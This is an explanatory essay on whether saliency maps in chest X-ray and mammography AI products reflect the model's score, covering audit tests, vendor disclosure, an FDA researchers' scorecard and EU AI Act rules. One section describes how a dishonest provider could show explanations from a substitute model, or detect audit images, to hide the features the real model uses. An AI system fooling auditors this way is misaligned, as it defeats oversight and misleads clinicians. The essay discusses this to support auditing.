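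Passing the covering tests doesn't prove that the map came from the classifier. Suppose a separate network outlines the effusion and the classifier happens to rely on the same fluid. Hiding the outlined area then lowers the score sharply, and by more than hiding random areas or the areas marked on other patients' maps. The outline also differs from the outline of a nodule, so it passes every covering test even though it doesn't depend on the classifier.

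### When the auditor doesn't trust the provider

Everything so far assumes that the vendor may be careless but is not deceptive. If the vendor might be deceiving its users, a single explanation is worthless as evidence. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares such a vendor to a bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it's because of their shoes. A rejected visitor can confirm that their shoes are scruffy and that they were refused entry, but they would need to see how the bouncer treats other visitors to check whether scruffy shoes always lead to rejection.

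A provider can make its decision with the real model, then build and explain a second model that avoids the forbidden information but gives the same answer for that input. Such a model always exists because it only has to agree with the real one on a single case. For a chest X-ray, the real classifier might rely on the letter in the corner while the displayed map comes from a substitute that uses only the lungs. On any one image, the map and the score would be fully consistent.

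The deception creates contradictions between cases, and an auditor with many queries can search for them. With the imaginary classifier, hiding the letter would change the score while the map stayed on the lungs, but the auditor has to think of hiding it. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that the chance of spotting such an inconsistency is low in practical settings. Their examples are decisions about people, such as loans, explained with if-then statements. A heatmap specifies much less than an if-then statement, so its contradictions are even harder to find.

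Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many queries an auditor needs. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within a small region around the image, and the auditor checks it against other cases in that region. A smaller region contains fewer cases. If the region covers half the range of each of 10 independent measurements, evenly distributed data will put about one case in 1,000 there. With 20 measurements, it's about one in a million, and a radiograph has tens of thousands of pixels. They conclude that, in high dimensions, users can't rule out that a system's explanations are completely made up.

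This result is less discouraging for a hospital because a hospital with query access can choose its test cases, while the auditor in the theory receives random ones. The hospital can make as many altered copies of one radiograph as it likes, all close to the original. But the copies are artificial, so good agreement on them doesn't guarantee good agreement on real patients. A dishonest vendor could also build a product that treats covered images differently from real ones, as in the attack that Rawal and colleagues repeated. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg add that a successful audit of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the provider.

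### Tests that only the vendor can run

Some checks require access to the model. The randomisation test is the most direct way to check whether the map depends on what the model has learned. The vendor can also compare the raw map with the one on the screen to see whether rescaling or an organ mask hides a change that the explanation method had detected. It can also check whether the same version of the same network produced both the map and the score, since a version mismatch looks the same as a bad explanation method from outside.

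The vendor can also search for worst cases much more effectively than an outsider. It can optimise alterations directly against its model's real score and saliency map, whereas Zhang and colleagues borrowed alterations from other models. The vendor can then measure how far the score and map can diverge under changes too small to see.

A hospital could rely on a third-party auditor with access to the full model, or even to the training data, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest, instead of taking the vendor's word for the results. Le Merrer and Trédan call for "provable" explanations, perhaps using cryptography, that would let a user check remotely where an explanation came from, but they don't supply a protocol for this.

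## What should vendors disclose, and what do the rules require?

A vendor could answer most of an auditor's questions in about a page, but none of the EU and US rules below requires the vendor to show that the saliency map tracks the model's score. A hospital therefore has to ask for this evidence itself, ideally before buying.

### Six things to disclose

| Item | What the vendor states | What it helps a customer spot |
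|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the map explains the score or only points to a location | A map that was never meant to change with the score |
| Source | The model, its version and the exact output behind the map | A map from another network, an old version or a different score |
| Method | The saliency method and the layer it uses | A method that gives every finding the same map |
| Display | Rescaling, smoothing, masks, thresholds and the colour scale | Processing that hides a change in the raw map |
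| Test results | Results for this version, next to null baselines | A map no better than a template |
| Known failures | The findings and kinds of image on which the map fails | Cases in which to ignore the map |

Vendors should first state what the map is for, because that determines which tests matter. A vendor that offers the map only to show a location should report how often that location is right. One that offers it as an explanation of the model's score also has to show that the map tracks the score.

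Vendors should disclose the layer as well as the method. On a 224-pixel image, Grad-CAM can use the 7 by 7 grid from the last block of a standard ResNet or the 14 by 14 grid from the block before it. The earlier block gives a finer map, but its cells don't add up to the logit as the last block's do, so a change in the score may not appear in the map.

Test results apply only to the version tested. Zain and colleagues got different randomisation results for the same method on different networks, so a vendor that retrains its classifier should repeat the tests, even if it hasn't changed the code that draws the map.

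A statement for an invented pneumothorax detector might read:

> Version 4.2 of our classifier produces a pneumothorax score and a heatmap to explain it. We compute the map with Grad-CAM from the last convolutional layer, as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and enlarge it to fit the radiograph. All images share one colour scale, and we do not mask any part of the map. We tested this version on 500 radiographs from three hospitals that supplied no training data. When we altered the images, the correlation between changes in the map and changes in the score was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.67), compared with 0.18 for an edge detector. Greying out the tenth of the image that the map ranks highest lowered the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for random areas of the same shape and 0.11 for areas from other patients' maps. With blur instead of grey, the falls were 0.19, 0.04 and 0.09.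 Maps from a copy of the classifier with random weights had a correlation of 0.06 with the original maps. The map is unreliable if the patient has a chest drain. In 31 of 60 such patients, hiding the highlighted area lowered the score by less than 0.05. The map shows only evidence in favour of pneumothorax, so evidence against it can lower the score without changing the map. The map is not suitable for deciding whether the score is correct.

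A customer can work out from the figures of 0.24 and 0.11 that just over half of the map's effect is specific to the patient. A hospital with query access can check all of these figures except the one for random weights.

If a separate network draws the overlay, a shorter statement will do:

> The outline comes from a separate network and shows where the software located a possible pneumothorax. It does not explain the score and may stay the same when the score changes.

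### A scorecard from researchers at the FDA

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scorecard that covers many of the same points. All four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the scorecard is a research proposal, not an FDA requirement.

The first half of the card describes the method, its intended users and task, its limitations and failure cases, and how the developer validated it. The second half reports results on four criteria:

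| Criterion | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the map stay similar after small changes to the image? | SSIM between maps before and after noise or rotation |
| Plausibility | Does the map match what an expert would mark? | Overlap with the expert's outline |
| Fidelity | Does the map reflect what the model used? | Randomisation and deletion tests |
| Usefulness | Does the map help clinicians with their task? | Accuracy or speed with and without the map |

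A method has to pass the first three criteria, which need only existing data, before a developer uses clinicians' time to test the fourth.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three on a lesion detector and 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. With synthetic images, they knew exactly where each lesion was. They compared Eigen-CAM, which ignores the logits, with Ablation-CAM, which removes one feature map at a time and measures how far the output falls. If $y$ is the output for a finding and $y_{-k}$ is the output without feature map $k$, that feature map gets the weight

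$$w_k = \frac{y - y_{-k}}{y}$$

In the earlier example with two feature maps and two findings, removing the first feature map does not change the logit for finding Q. Ablation-CAM therefore gives that map a weight of zero and marks the correct patch for Q, whereas Eigen-CAM marked the wrong one.

The heatmaps varied noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen-CAM and scored better on fidelity. When the team masked the area Eigen-CAM ranked highest, the detector's accuracy barely fell. The case study involved only one detector and no clinicians, so it illustrates the scorecard but does not show that the scorecard picks out useful maps.

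None of the four criteria directly measures tracking. Lago and colleagues write that a good explanation changes with the model's output, but their consistency criterion rewards a map for staying the same, so a fixed template would get full marks on it. They compare the map's stability with the detector's overall accuracy, not with its score for each image. Adding PSC would close this gap.

One of their fidelity examples also conflicts with tracking. When the team hid the area that a map ranked highest, the prediction stayed the same but the map changed a lot, and they took this as a sign of higher fidelity. If the score also stayed the same, this is decoupling. A deletion test would also count the unchanged prediction against the map, because the prediction apparently didn't depend on the highlighted area. The change in the map may still be legitimate, since the map can't keep marking something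 that is no longer in the image.

Testing plausibility before fidelity is also risky. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that relies on patient information in the background of the image. A faithful map of this classifier would highlight that information and so match the experts' outlines poorly. Under the proposed order, the map would fail at the second step and might never reach the fidelity test, which would show that the classifier is at fault. Testing fidelity first would avoid this.

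The scorecard sets no pass marks, and its developers say that each application needs its own. A vendor could therefore report poor results in every field and still have a complete card.

### Checklists cover research papers

Radiology's reporting checklists require less. CLAIM, a checklist published by Mongan, Moy and Kahn in 2020 for papers on AI in medical imaging, has an item for describing explanation methods, such as saliency maps, and how researchers validated them. The item doesn't prescribe a test or a null baseline. CLAIM also applies to papers, so a vendor can sell a product without filling it in.

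Researchers rarely measured the quality of explanations before CLAIM. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of 490 radiology studies of deep learning, published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 used explanation methods, and only one formally measured the quality of its explanations. According to the paper, the field will likely develop a standard for explanations similar to STARD, the reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. For now, buyers have no agreed way to compare products that companies advertise as explainable.

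### What EU law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a disclosure rule for saliency maps. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, robustness and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

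A vendor whose product includes a saliency map would therefore have to describe it. The article doesn't mention saliency maps, though, or require any test of an explanation. Its most useful requirement for a customer is that the instructions be "concise, complete, correct and clear". If a manual claimed that a map shows why a score is high, but the map came from a separate network, the manual would arguably be incorrect. A vendor could avoid the problem by claiming only that the map shows a location.

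The AAI Institute's guidance for engineers, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, treats explanation techniques as a direct way to provide the information that Article 13 requires. This may encourage vendors to add Grad-CAM to a product without checking whether the maps track the model's score.

Article 13 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law. Medical devices belong to the second group, as *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes.

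Even then, many products may be exempt from Article 13. A vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the Act's cut-off date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A chest X-ray tool on sale today could therefore stay exempt for years. The European Union also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law protects people equally well, so that the Commission can limit certain duties under the Act, including those in Article 13.

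Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it hardly helps here. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions an organisation makes using a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* concludes that the right doesn't apply to medical devices. An X-ray tool sold for triaging emergency patients might be an exception, because Annex III lists systems for that purpose.

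Where the right to an explanation applies, the organisation has to explain the AI's role in its decision and the main elements of that decision. A hospital could do this by writing that the software flagged a possible pneumothorax and a radiologist confirmed it. It wouldn't need to mention or test a saliency map.

The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to apply from the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

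Other EU law also takes precedence over the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the right matters only where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides no right to an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it probably doesn't cover a diagnosis by a radiologist who consulted software. Rudin (2018) adds in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it isn't clear whether an explanation under the GDPR has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

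### What the FDA expects

The US 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from FDA oversight. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a vendor can't avoid oversight by adding explanations.

The FDA, with the Canadian and British regulators, published principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021 and for transparency in June 2024. Under the 2024 principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data, and information about the model where appropriate. The review describes both sets as nonbinding but likely to influence what companies submit.

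FDA guidance documents, including the January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software, are also recommendations. An FDA reviewer could still ask for evidence about a saliency map in an individual case, especially if the company claims that the map explains the score.

### Should a product explain single cases at all?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam doubted that maps are worth keeping, even with better disclosure, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argued that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, and warned against making explanations a condition for clinical use. They would rely on rigorous validation, testing how well the model performs on data from its own hospital and from others.

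Validation can expose some faults without a saliency map. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes mammography models that learned the image characteristics of one manufacturer's equipment and performed worse on other equipment. Anyone who tests such a model on images from several manufacturers' equipment will see the drop in performance.

It's harder to catch a fault that is present in every hospital. Suppose that 160 of 200 patients with pneumothorax already have a chest drain, and a model that relies on drains detects 152 of them (95%) but only 16 of the 40 untreated patients (40%). Its overall sensitivity is 84%, and other hospitals with a similar mix of patients will get about the same result. Comparing patients with and without drains would reveal the fault, but somebody has to think of doing it. A saliency map that highlights the drain could prompt them to.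 This is a good argument for using maps when auditing a model, but a much weaker one for showing a map to a radiologist with every patient.

Rudin objects to explaining black-box models after the fact and favors building models that people can understand from the start. She mainly argues that an explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know when.

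The argument is strongest against surrogates, because a saliency map often isn't meant to imitate the whole model. An occlusion map, for instance, shows real changes in the score, so it is incomplete rather than wrong. Rudin separately objects to incomplete maps because knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell the user how it uses it. She shows two maps of the same dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. She also criticises researchers who show only the map for the correct answer, since this hides the problem.

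Rudin's alternative, using models that are interpretable in themselves, has the best support outside imaging. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as three simple rules based on age, sex and previous offences. Individual pixels don't have clear meanings as those factors do, but Rudin says that some forms of interpretability can still be built into image models without losing accuracy.

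One such design compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical examples the model has learned. Suppose a model calculates its logit as 4 times the similarity to a malignant prototype, minus 3 times the similarity to a benign one, minus 2. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, the logit is 1.0 and the score is 0.73. If the first similarity falls to 0.4, the logit falls to −1.0 and the score to 0.27. A screen that shows the two similarities will always track the score, because the score is calculated from them. A user may still not know which feature of the image made it similar to the prototype, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that poorly designed prototypes can mislead.

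Rudin proposes two possible rules. The first would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For a chest X-ray product, this would add one line to the disclosure, such as an AUC of 0.93 for the product and 0.91 for the best interpretable model. The hospital could then decide whether the difference justifies the loss of interpretability.

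The third option is to keep the maps but test and label them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* comes close to this view. It calls post hoc explanations crucial for auditing the black boxes now in clinical use, but says there is a strong argument for an interpretable model if one performs comparably. Even Rudin accepts some use for explanations in audits. She believes that explaining one black box, a neural network, would have revealed that it relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays. She also suggests labelling many explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

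A warning deep in a manual is unlikely to change how anyone reads a warm-coloured patch, because in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, the type of explanation influenced physicians even when they weren't aware of it. A "location only" label would have to appear next to the map.

### How much of this is a trade secret?

Vendors have a commercial reason to disclose little. Rudin points out that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if customers could see and copy a simple model. She writes that the documentation for COMPAS suggests people could understand the model if the company published it, but publishing it would reveal a trade secret. She also sees a conflict of responsibility, because the company profits from the model while someone else suffers when a prediction is wrong.

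Another defence of secrecy is that people could game a model they understand. Rudin replies that this mostly happens when a model measures the wrong thing. If a credit score rewards real creditworthiness, people who try to raise their scores will become more creditworthy. The defence is weaker still for radiographs, since patients can't easily change how their lungs look. An attacker could alter the image file, but Zhang and colleagues attacked the vendor's prototype this way without knowing its architecture or weights.

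These arguments concern publishing the model itself, which the six-item disclosure doesn't require. Grad-CAM is a published method, and nobody can rebuild a classifier from a version number, a colour scale or a PSC of 0.62. Naming the layer reveals slightly more, but "the last convolutional layer" describes thousands of networks. The results may embarrass a company or help a competitor's sales team, but they don't show how to build the model.

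A vendor that needs to protect some details can disclose them to fewer people. The AI Act already works this way, since authorities and assessment bodies receive the technical documentation while customers receive the instructions for use. For models that serve the public, Rudin suggests instead that a funder pay the developer a lump sum and release the model to everyone, so the developer wouldn't have to earn its money from licences.
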